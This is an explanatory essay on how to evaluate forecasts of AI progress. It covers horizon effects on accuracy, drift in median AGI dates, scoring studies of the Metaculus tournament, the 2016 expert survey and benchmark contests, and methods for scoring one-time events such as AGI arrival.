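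For its first repeated question, LEAP asked participants in 2025 and again nine months later to estimate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. If somebody could have predicted this narrowing in 2025, the superforecasters were neglecting information in the experts' views. But everyone lived through the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions are close to a single observation and can prove little.

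### How errors should grow with the horizon

Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann turned the same idea into tests that use several horizons at once. Compare an early forecast of Y with a later one. When the later forecast is made, the revision is already known, so the remaining error of a good forecaster has no correlation with it. The squared errors then add up:

E(Y − early forecast)² = E(Y − later forecast)² + E(later forecast − early forecast)².

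If forecasts made one year ahead typically miss by 9 points and people typically revise their forecasts by 12 points between three years and one year ahead, the three-year forecasts should miss by √(81 + 144) = 15 points. If the three-year forecasts miss by only 11 points, the revisions still reduced the error but were larger than the news justified. The equation also implies that neither the errors nor the typical revision between an early forecast and the final one can shrink as the horizon grows.

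Some of the bounds can be tested before the outcome Y is known, because a late forecast can replace it. For a target in 2040, the average squared revision between 2026 and 2028 should be at least as large as that between 2027 and 2028. LEAP could test this long before 2040 if it repeats enough such questions for the averages to be reliable.

The equation holds for forecasts of the mean, whereas LEAP mostly collects medians. This difference matters even more when the outcome is an estimate, as with revenue or time horizons. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that random measurement error leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' losses unchanged only for a family of losses suited to means. That family includes squared error but not absolute error, the usual loss for medians.

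For example, if the true value is 10, a measurement might be 12 with probability 60% and 7 with probability 40%, which averages 10. The average absolute error is 2.4 for a forecast of 10 and 2.0 for a forecast of 12, so the wrong forecast scores better. The average squared error is 6 for the forecast of 10 and 10 for the forecast of 12, so the correct forecast scores better, and by the same difference of 4 as with a perfect measurement.

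Better measurement also makes differences in forecast accuracy easier to detect. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared professional forecasts of US growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, using several measures of growth. More precise measures gave more convincing evidence that the shorter-horizon forecasts were better.

### Why a median arrival date moves later

Forecasters often report a median arrival date, which should shift on average as time passes. Each month without the event rules out the earliest dates in the distribution and moves the median later. A forecaster can therefore predict the direction of most revisions without having made a mistake.

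How fast the date moves depends on the shape of the forecast. Let S(t) be the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t, and m the current median date, so that S(m) = ½S(t). Differentiating both sides gives

rate at which m moves later = (chance of arrival per month now) / (chance of arrival per month at m),

where each chance assumes that the milestone hasn't arrived by then. If the chance is constant, the median moves one month later every month and always stays the same distance away.

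If the chance of arrival is the same every month, the median date still moves later by about 0.31 months per month on average, even after allowing for the possibility of arrival, which would bring the date forward to the present. The mean date does not drift, because the rare large drop exactly offsets the many small delays.

In August 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, a move of 16 months in 11 months. The table shows how three forecasts with a median 20 months ahead would have changed if the only news had been that no such system had arrived.

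| Shape of the August 2025 forecast | Chance of arrival within 11 months | Shift of the median after 11 months without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 40 months | 28% | 5.5 months |
| Constant chance each month | 32% | 11 months |
| Long tail, S(t) = 20/(20 + t) | 35% | 22 months |

The actual shift of 16 months falls between the last two. With a constant chance, 5 of those months would need another explanation, such as discouraging news or a change in who was forecasting. With the long tail, the passage of time alone would have moved the date by more than 16 months, so the other news must have been encouraging. We can't tell from the two medians alone whether forecasters became more pessimistic.

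It is similarly unclear whether individual forecasters add information to a trend. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks how named people changed their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Anyone who expected the previous direction to continue would have been wrong in both 2025 and 2026. According to the post, people who update correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Median dates, however, can be expected to drift somewhat later, so the 2025 changes may need little explanation. The 2026 changes went against that drift, so explaining them requires new information.

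Probabilities for fixed dates avoid the problem. In its April–May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen. The median probability was 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If a later wave repeats the question, changes in these three probabilities should be unpredictable, even though the median date should tend to move later.

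## Does accuracy on AI questions fall with the horizon?

Studies of AI forecasts have found no clear fall in accuracy at longer horizons, but the studies are small and could easily have missed a large fall.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. For each one, Prieto took the pooled forecast at the moment the question closed and compared it with a uniform distribution over the plausible range:

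score = log₂(forecast density at the outcome / uniform density at the outcome).

A score of zero means a forecast did no better than the uniform distribution, and higher scores are better. The mean score was 0.701 bits, so the forecasts typically assigned the actual outcome about 1.6 times the density that a uniform distribution would. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times the uniform density.

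Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts show no overall bias across the 69 questions.

Prieto then regressed the score on the horizon, counted from the question's close. He found no relation, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002. He doesn't state the unit, but only days make sense. Half the scores lay between −0.165 and 1.502, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.24 bits. The standard error of a slope is

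standard deviation of the scores / (√n × standard deviation of the horizons).

With 69 questions and a standard error of about 0.001, the horizons must have had a standard deviation of about 150. That is plausible if the unit is days, but 150 weeks is almost three years, which is impossible for questions that all opened and resolved within about four years.

A slope of −0.002 a day is a loss of 0.73 bits a year, slightly more than the whole mean score. The forecasters could therefore have lost their entire advantage over a uniform distribution within a year, or gained as much, without the regression detecting it. The true loss would have to be about 1 bit a year for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Prieto appropriately concludes only that there is no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead.

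Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus raised two objections to the other comparisons. Prieto had described the forecasters as narrowly beating chance, partly because only about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Mühlbacher replied that even a perfect forecast can fall short of that. The sum of two dice has eleven possible values, so a uniform forecast gives each one a probability of 1/11. The correct forecast gives a higher probability only to the sums from 5 to 9, so it scores above zero only two-thirds of the time. Its average score is just 0.19 bits, because the dice are hard to predict. A low score against a uniform distribution may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question more than the skill of the forecaster. Prieto agreed that a better baseline should replace the uniform distribution where one exists, but he didn't think these questions had one.

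Mühlbacher also thought it unfair to compare the AI questions' scores at close with the site's average. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. If long horizons make forecasting harder, they may explain part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 bits. The gap could equally arise because AI is a harder subject to forecast, and we can't distinguish these explanations using the two averages alone.

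### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected forecasts from machine-learning researchers, who each answered a random selection of the questions. For 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, researchers estimated in how many years each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore checked the median answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023).

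The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to. Levermore therefore read the forecasts at five and a half years and allowed one more year for results to appear. He judged that AI systems had managed ten of the 32 tasks. He rounded each probability down to the nearest level the researchers had given, so a task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten counted as 10%. For four tasks, the probability was below 10%, and he rounded it up.

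| Probability used | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

These figures give a Brier score of 0.21, which matches Levermore's corrected score. He had first published 0.19, then reversed his rulings on two disputed tasks. A constant forecast of 31%, the share of tasks achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Against that base rate, the researchers' skill score is 0.01 with the corrected rulings and 0.13 with the original ones. The baseline relies on hindsight, and a result that depends this much on two rulings is weak evidence either way.

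Levermore's rounding apparently didn't make the researchers look worse than they were, although he suspected it had. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities, instead of rounding, gives a score of 0.22.

The researchers judged the overall pace well. Under the straight-line method, they expected about nine of the tasks to be achieved, and ten were. Levermore found that moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse. The evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first is weaker. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible reassignments is 0.27, and about 11% of them score at least as well as the real forecasts.

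Levermore scored every task at the same horizon, so his analysis can't show whether accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) reports a similar Brier score, 0.22, on AI forecasts for a single year. But Brundage wrote his own questions, so the two scores don't show that forecasting AI five years ahead is as easy as forecasting it one year ahead.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen of the tasks had a median forecast date of 2026, and AI systems could already do six of them by February 2023. Researchers also gave an earlier median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey.

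### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test and a test of recognising images altered to fool the system. The table shows the results for 2022.

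| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made some ranges too narrow, but the MATH result was far beyond what almost all of them expected.

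That result came from the model Minerva, which its developers published on 30 June, the day the question resolved. If they had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%. The forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, and less accurate than a forecast of no change.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports much better results for the following year. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts, and Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU, although they had an extra month to gather information.

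The forecasts for June 2022 and the new ones for June 2023 both had horizons of ten to eleven months. The MATH forecasts differed so much in accuracy mainly because Minerva came out between the two rounds of forecasting.

In the original contest in 2021, Hypermind's forecasters also predicted a MATH score of 21% for June 2023, twenty-two months ahead, which was 48.6 points too low. Their error at ten months was smaller, at 37.6 points. As a share of the error from predicting no change, though, it fell from 0.87 at ten months to 0.78 at twenty-two, because the score had risen further from its starting value of 6.9%. Neither comparison is strong evidence of how accuracy changes with the horizon, since the forecasters missed both targets for largely the same reason.

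Only some later benchmark forecasts were too low. XPT participants' 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low, but in the 2025 AI Digest survey the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and two others were almost exact. Raising every new forecast to correct for the errors of 2021 would have made some of them worse.

### Why comparisons between horizons mislead

People ask different questions about the distant future than about next month. A forecasting platform might ask which company will have the best model in four weeks, which is hard to predict, and whether AI will cause a major war within ten years, which most forecasters will correctly call unlikely. The ten-year forecasts could then score better even if forecasts on any given question are less accurate the further ahead they are made.

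A platform's average score can improve as the horizon grows even if longer forecasts are worse on each kind of question. For example, forecasts on hard questions might have an average Brier score of 0.16 one month ahead and 0.24 a year ahead, while those on easy questions score 0.02 and 0.06. If the platform has only hard questions at one month and only easy ones at a year, its average score improves from 0.16 to 0.06.

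The same pattern appears in real forecasting data. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, another public forecasting site. Across all forecasts, the correlation between the Brier score and the time to resolution was almost zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that stayed open longer even received slightly better forecasts on average. But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites.

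niplav also estimated how far ahead forecasts stop being better than chance. The answers ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the site, the fitted curve and whether the comparison was within or between questions. The long estimates come from extending nearly flat curves far beyond the data, so they can't support any claim about forecasts for 2050.

Rethink Priorities, which drew on niplav's work and the same two sites, found that people overestimated the chance that a question would resolve as yes, apparently more so at longer horizons. If AI questions show the same bias, combining "will it happen?" questions with forecasts of benchmark scores could hide it, because people have often underestimated those scores.

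Analysts can score only the questions that have already resolved, which leaves out the longest horizons. When Prieto wrote, 42 of the 111 Metaculus questions still had no clear answer, and none of the six-year forecasts could have come due. Scoring only resolved questions can also bias the results, as with the XPT's Olympiad question, because questions with a deadline can resolve early only as yes.

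Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred such questions with a ten-year deadline. If thirty of the events happen, spread evenly over the decade, nine will have happened after three years. Only those nine questions will have resolved by then, and the forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.49. After ten years, the score on all hundred questions is 0.21. Waiting until the original deadline to score every question, even those that resolve early, prevents this bias.

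Finally, one surprise can affect every open question. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 10% chance at six tasks that it went on to manage, all involving language, code, speech or video. They gave it a 50% chance at four tasks that it did not manage, which were three video-game challenges and folding laundry. Researchers underestimated one group of techniques and overestimated progress in games and robotics, so the 32 tasks provide far fewer than 32 independent tests.

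In the Metaculus tournament, the largest errors on computing power came from a rise in the price of graphics processors, which Prieto attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. He calculates his confidence interval as if the 69 questions were independent. If one such shock affected several of them, the slope is probably more uncertain than the interval indicates, and the data could be consistent with an even steeper loss of accuracy.

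Shared surprises are especially troublesome when people make all their forecasts at the same time, as in Steinhardt's first contest. Every two-year forecast in that contest was for 2023, so an analyst can't tell whether those forecasts failed because of the two-year horizon or because 2023 was an unusual year.

### Forecasting the same target repeatedly

A better design asks for forecasts of the same target at several lead times, for example the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2028, forecast 24, 12, 6 and 3 months ahead. The surveys of economists that Isiklar and Lahiri used already work this way. The analyst compares each target only with itself:

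difference = score at 3 months − score at 12 months.

A hard question lowers the scores at both lead times, so most of its difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the scores at each lead time have variance σ² and the two scores for a target have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Asking the same questions at both horizons can make the estimate much more precise. If scores vary as much as in the Metaculus tournament and the true loss between 3 and 12 months is 0.3 bits, an analyst who asks different questions at each horizon would need about 540 independent questions in total for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. About 80 would be enough if the analyst asked the same questions at both horizons and the correlation between each question's two scores were 0.7.

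Forecasters need to make new forecasts at each lead time. A platform's pooled forecast can include predictions that people entered long ago and never revised, and one reader asked Steinhardt whether this explained Hypermind's poor result on MMLU. It also helps to use the same forecasters at every lead time, since those who stay interested in a question for two years may differ from those who join in the last month.

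Repeating the forecasts doesn't remove the effect of surprises that affect all the benchmarks at once. If a breakthrough arrives in mid-2028, the earlier forecasts for every benchmark at the end of that year will look less accurate than the later ones. Repeating the whole exercise for targets at the end of 2029, 2030 and so on would address this.

Hypermind's forecasts for MATH in June 2023 are a small example of accuracy improving as the horizon shortens. The forecast made in August 2021 missed by 48.6 points, but the outcome fell within the range forecasters predicted a year later. Most of the improvement probably came from one event, the publication of Minerva, so a different year might show almost no gain between the same two lead times.

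### Longer horizons outside AI

AI forecasting is too young to have many results at ten years or more. In a review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence from other fields and found little that he could score. Many old forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and even precise forecasts could be hard to check. The two sources available for checking a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 gave substantially different figures.

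The review also reports results from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They are given as AUC, a measure of discrimination: the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants scored roughly 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above that and about as high as they did at 125 days. However, most forecasts in the project had horizons of only one to six months, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

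*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has the longest scored horizons. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. The 1988 group had 13 participants, including four experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including eleven experts on proliferation and nine on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. All participants spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities in steps of 10%.

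Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions resolved yes. The table combines all three horizons. The skill score compares the forecasts with a constant base rate.

| Forecasters and subject | Mean Brier score | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on proliferation | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| Generalists on proliferation | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.25 |
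| Experts on borders | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.24 |
| Generalists on borders | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.28 |

Expertise clearly improved long-range forecasts about proliferation but not about borders, even though the questions had a similar form.

Brier scores rose by about 0.002 for each extra year of horizon on proliferation questions and 0.005 on border questions. Part of this rise would occur even if skill stayed constant, because a rare event has more time to happen over 25 years than over five. Only one of the 42 proliferation questions had resolved yes after five years, compared with four after ten and five after 25. A forecaster who knew these rates and gave them as the probability for every question would have scored 0.023 at five years, 0.086 at ten and 0.105 at 25. That is an increase of about 0.08 over twenty years, while the actual forecasters' scores rose by only about 0.04,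 so their skill relative to the base rate did not fall.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, reports discrimination separately for each horizon. For 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the AUC was 0.97 for experts and 0.89 for generalists, and the experts' lead was larger at longer horizons. Even the five-year forecasts of border changes reached only 0.86, so the subject mattered more than the horizon.

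Participants did make one error that is specific to long horizons. If the chance of an event in each period is f, and the periods are independent, its chance over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the risk is constant over time, a 10% chance in five years implies 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasts starting at 10% or more rose more slowly than this, with the proliferation experts coming closest. A slower rise isn't always a mistake, because the risk may not be constant. The formula would be a poor standard for AI milestones, since many people expect the chance of arrival in a given year to grow as systems improve.

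These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but they come from favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and they describe the period as placid. AI benchmark scores can rise by tens of points in a year, so it would be surprising if accuracy on AI questions held up as well over longer horizons.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea account for the five proliferation questions that turned out yes, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both the 1988 and 1997 sets. Recoding Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the experts' lead, so their advantage doesn't depend on how that borderline case is coded. But if North Korea had never tested a weapon, two of the five positive outcomes would disappear, and people who had given it a high probability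 would look alarmist.

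## Scoring forecasts of events that happen once

The nuclear forecasts in the previous section had five positive outcomes to score. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can arrive only once, and most of the methods described so far need many outcomes. Scaled errors need past changes in the target, which an arrival date doesn't have. The tests of information content use the variance of the outcomes or their correlation with the forecasts, neither of which can be calculated from a single outcome.

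What an analyst can still do depends on the event:

- If the event has happened, like the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, each forecast has an error. Somebody who predicted the medal for 2030 was off by five years. But only other people's forecasts can show whether five years is a large error.
- If the event has not happened yet, as with AGI on most definitions, an analyst can score only the part of the forecast that covers the years so far.
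- If the event may never happen, or would leave nobody alive to score it, some of the usual scores stop working.

### Events that may never happen

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median forecast was a 65% chance that such a system will exist by 2100 and a 73% chance that one will ever exist.

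A forecast that gives digital minds a 73% chance of ever arriving has no finite average date, and a forecast that they will probably never arrive has no median date either. The 73% forecast also has an infinite continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If digital minds arrive, the forecast probability levels off at 73% when it should be 100%, which adds 0.27² ≈ 0.07 to the score in every later year. The analyst therefore has to stop the calculation at a fixed date, such as 2100.

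Respondents often mentioned that a catastrophe could stop the technology from arriving. If someone gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, and that forecast includes a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, then their forecast assuming no catastrophe is about 56%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates because they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Asking about that risk separately would avoid this.

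Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because they can only be scored if humanity survives. The Brier score of a forecast p is then always p², so forecasters get the best score by answering zero, whatever they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. If humanity survives, the median superforecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the median expert 94%, which is a very small difference.

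If humanity survives, even very different forecasts of extinction risk will score almost the same. According to a reader's comment under the announcement, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Forecasts of 5% and one in twenty million imply survival probabilities of 95% and almost 100%.

### What one outcome can show

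Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and forecaster B gives it 20%. An analyst can compare the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

- If AGI arrives, the outcome favours A by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to 1.
- If it doesn't, the outcome favours B by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 to 1.

These are likelihood ratios, and a reader can multiply them by the odds they started with. Somebody who initially trusted A and B equally should put 71% on A if AGI arrives and 62% on B if it doesn't. (This treats A's and B's probabilities as the only two candidates for the right one.)

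In the XPT, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91 = 1.09 to 1. It would take 36 independent questions like this one, all resolving no, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

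A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. About half of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance don't happen, so either result is consistent with a 50% forecast. An analyst needs about thirty independent events that a forecaster rated at 20% to tell whether such events happen 20% or 40% of the time.

The comparison may also reward unjustified confidence. If AGI arrives by 2030, a third forecaster who said 90% beats A by 1.8 to 1, even if nobody had good grounds for 90% beforehand. If A and B are both badly wrong, the likelihood ratio shows only which is less wrong.

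### Scoring a date that has not arrived

Nobody has to wait until 2030 to begin comparing A and B. Each year without AGI uses up some of the probability that they gave to an early arrival. If S(t) is the probability a forecaster gave to no arrival by time t, then

likelihood ratio in favour of B so far = S_B(t) / S_A(t).

The table assumes that both made their forecasts at the end of 2025 and that each expects the same chance of arrival every year.

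| Year | A: chance of no arrival by the end of the year | B: chance of no arrival by the end of the year | If AGI has not arrived, favours B by | If AGI arrives during the year, favours A by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 87% | 96% | 1.10 | 2.97 |
| 2027 | 76% | 91% | 1.21 | 2.70 |
| 2028 | 66% | 87% | 1.33 | 2.46 |
| 2029 | 57% | 84% | 1.46 | 2.24 |
| 2030 | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 2.04 |

Five years without AGI amount to one test rather than five separate ones, because the yearly ratios of 1.10 multiply to the same 1.6 that the analyst would have calculated by waiting until the end of 2030.

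The partial score depends on when each forecaster expected the event, so a single probability for 2030 isn't enough to calculate it. If A had put the whole 50% on 2029 and 2030, three years without AGI would count slightly against B, by 1.14 to 1, because A had ruled out an arrival in those years and B hadn't.

The only outcome that affects the partial score is whether AGI has arrived. If AI systems improve much faster than B expected during 2027 but fall short of AGI, the year still counts in B's favour. An analyst who wants to use that progress as evidence needs forecasts of the progress itself.

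### Ninety-five predictions and no outcome

People have been predicting human-level AI since Alan Turing's time, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Kaj Sotala and others collected all the predictions they could find, though the list is incomplete, according to the post *AI timeline predictions*. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used 95 of these predictions to study how well people predict the arrival of AI. Human-level AI did not exist yet, so they could not compare the predictions with an actual arrival date.

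One thing they could examine was disagreement. They found that expert predictions contradict each other, which by itself puts a lower limit on the average error. If the predictions are x₁ to xₙ, then for any arrival date y,

average of |xᵢ − y| ≥ average of |xᵢ − median of the predictions|.

Suppose five experts predict that AI will arrive in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2100. Their average error will be smallest if it arrives in 2050, the median, and even then it will be 20 years. One of them may still be exactly right, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

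Researchers can also compare new predictions with old ones that have already failed. Predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. If people gave the same interval decades ago and were wrong, the current dates look less trustworthy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who thinks AI has the same small chance of arriving every year should always give a median date equally far ahead, and may be right to do so.

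The data also allow a test of the "Maes–Garreau law", which claims that people tend to predict a future technology just within their own lifetime. If so, older people should expect AI much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, so any such effect is either very weak or hidden by something else. This finding removes one reason to distrust the predictions, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

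The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traces it to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public dataset doesn't record who was an expert. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues quoted the result in 2026 without the correction. Even if correct, the result would have had limited value, because two groups can give similar dates and both be right.

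### Short-run accuracy as a guide

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so people may rely on the forecasters who did best on questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT to test whether those forecasters hold different views about long-run risk, comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

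A clear correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of risk would have been a reason to move towards the more accurate forecasters' views. The lack of one doesn't help resolve the disagreement, but it doesn't mean that the high and low estimates are equally credible either.

A real relationship could also have gone undetected, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.27 × √0.3 = 0.15, about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 participants.

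Another, simpler explanation is that people who give similar short-run forecasts will get similar scores, however much they disagree about 2100. A comment under the institute's announcement quotes the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI risk.

The pooled result may also hide differences between subjects. The experts gave higher estimates of long-run risk than the superforecasters, especially for AI, and were more accurate on all four resolved AI questions. This is only slight evidence for the experts' view of AI risk, because the AI outcomes were closely related and expecting fast progress on mathematics benchmarks is different from expecting a catastrophe. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk,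 which suggests that a general outlook, and not just knowledge of AI, influenced their answers.

The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the longer horizons should make the comparison more useful. If the people who did well on the 2024 questions also do well on the 2030 ones, short-run accuracy will be a better guide to forecasts made about eight years ahead, though not necessarily to forecasts for 2100.

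### Milestones on the way

Another approach is to score forecasts of intermediate steps. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Readers could then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of whichever group did best. The review cites the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who substantially outperform simple baselines.

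Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that forecasters who are well calibrated on precise short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones. Nobody has worked out how to turn milestone scores into weights for long-range forecasts. It is also hard to tell how far a milestone is from the goal. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or a long way off, depending on what the other 20% require.

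Milestones are most useful when people with different long-range views disagree about how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own would be a reason to reconsider long timelines. Suppose people who expect AGI soon give this an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and people who expect AGI much later give it 30%. If it happens, the outcome favours the first group's view by about 2.7 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the second group's view by 3.5 to 1. If both groups give a benchmark score a 90% chance, the result can't show which view is better. The agreement on shorter-run indicators in the XPT suggests that useful milestones are hard to find.

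Some one-time events can be forecast from the trend in a measurable quantity. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which led Russell and Norvig to predict correctly that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Because the ratings formed a series, an analyst could have tested the method on earlier years. AGI has no agreed rating of this kind. A single success remembered decades later is also weak evidence for the method in general. Experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the most important problems in the field.

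### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good track records into two panels that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. If the people on the other panel are carefully trying to forecast accurately, the best way to predict their median is to do the same.

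Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If everyone says zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number. The others can then win only by doing the modelling themselves.

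A more general version gives each forecaster i a signal θᵢ, which is the true value θ plus random noise. More effort reduces the noise. The forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and to the average forecast f̄, with weight π. Their best forecast is

f = (α E[θ | θᵢ] + π E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π).

The noise averages zero, so for a forecaster with no other information, their own signal is the best guess of both the truth and the average forecast. They should therefore report f = θᵢ, which is an honest answer. A larger prize increases π and makes effort more worthwhile, but it doesn't change what the forecaster should report.

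Now suppose every signal contains the same error b. The forecasters' calculation doesn't change, so they still report their signals. Both panels settle near θ + b, agree with each other and win their prizes. Their agreement doesn't reveal the error. A forecaster who notices it will earn less by correcting it, unless they expect the other panel to notice it too.

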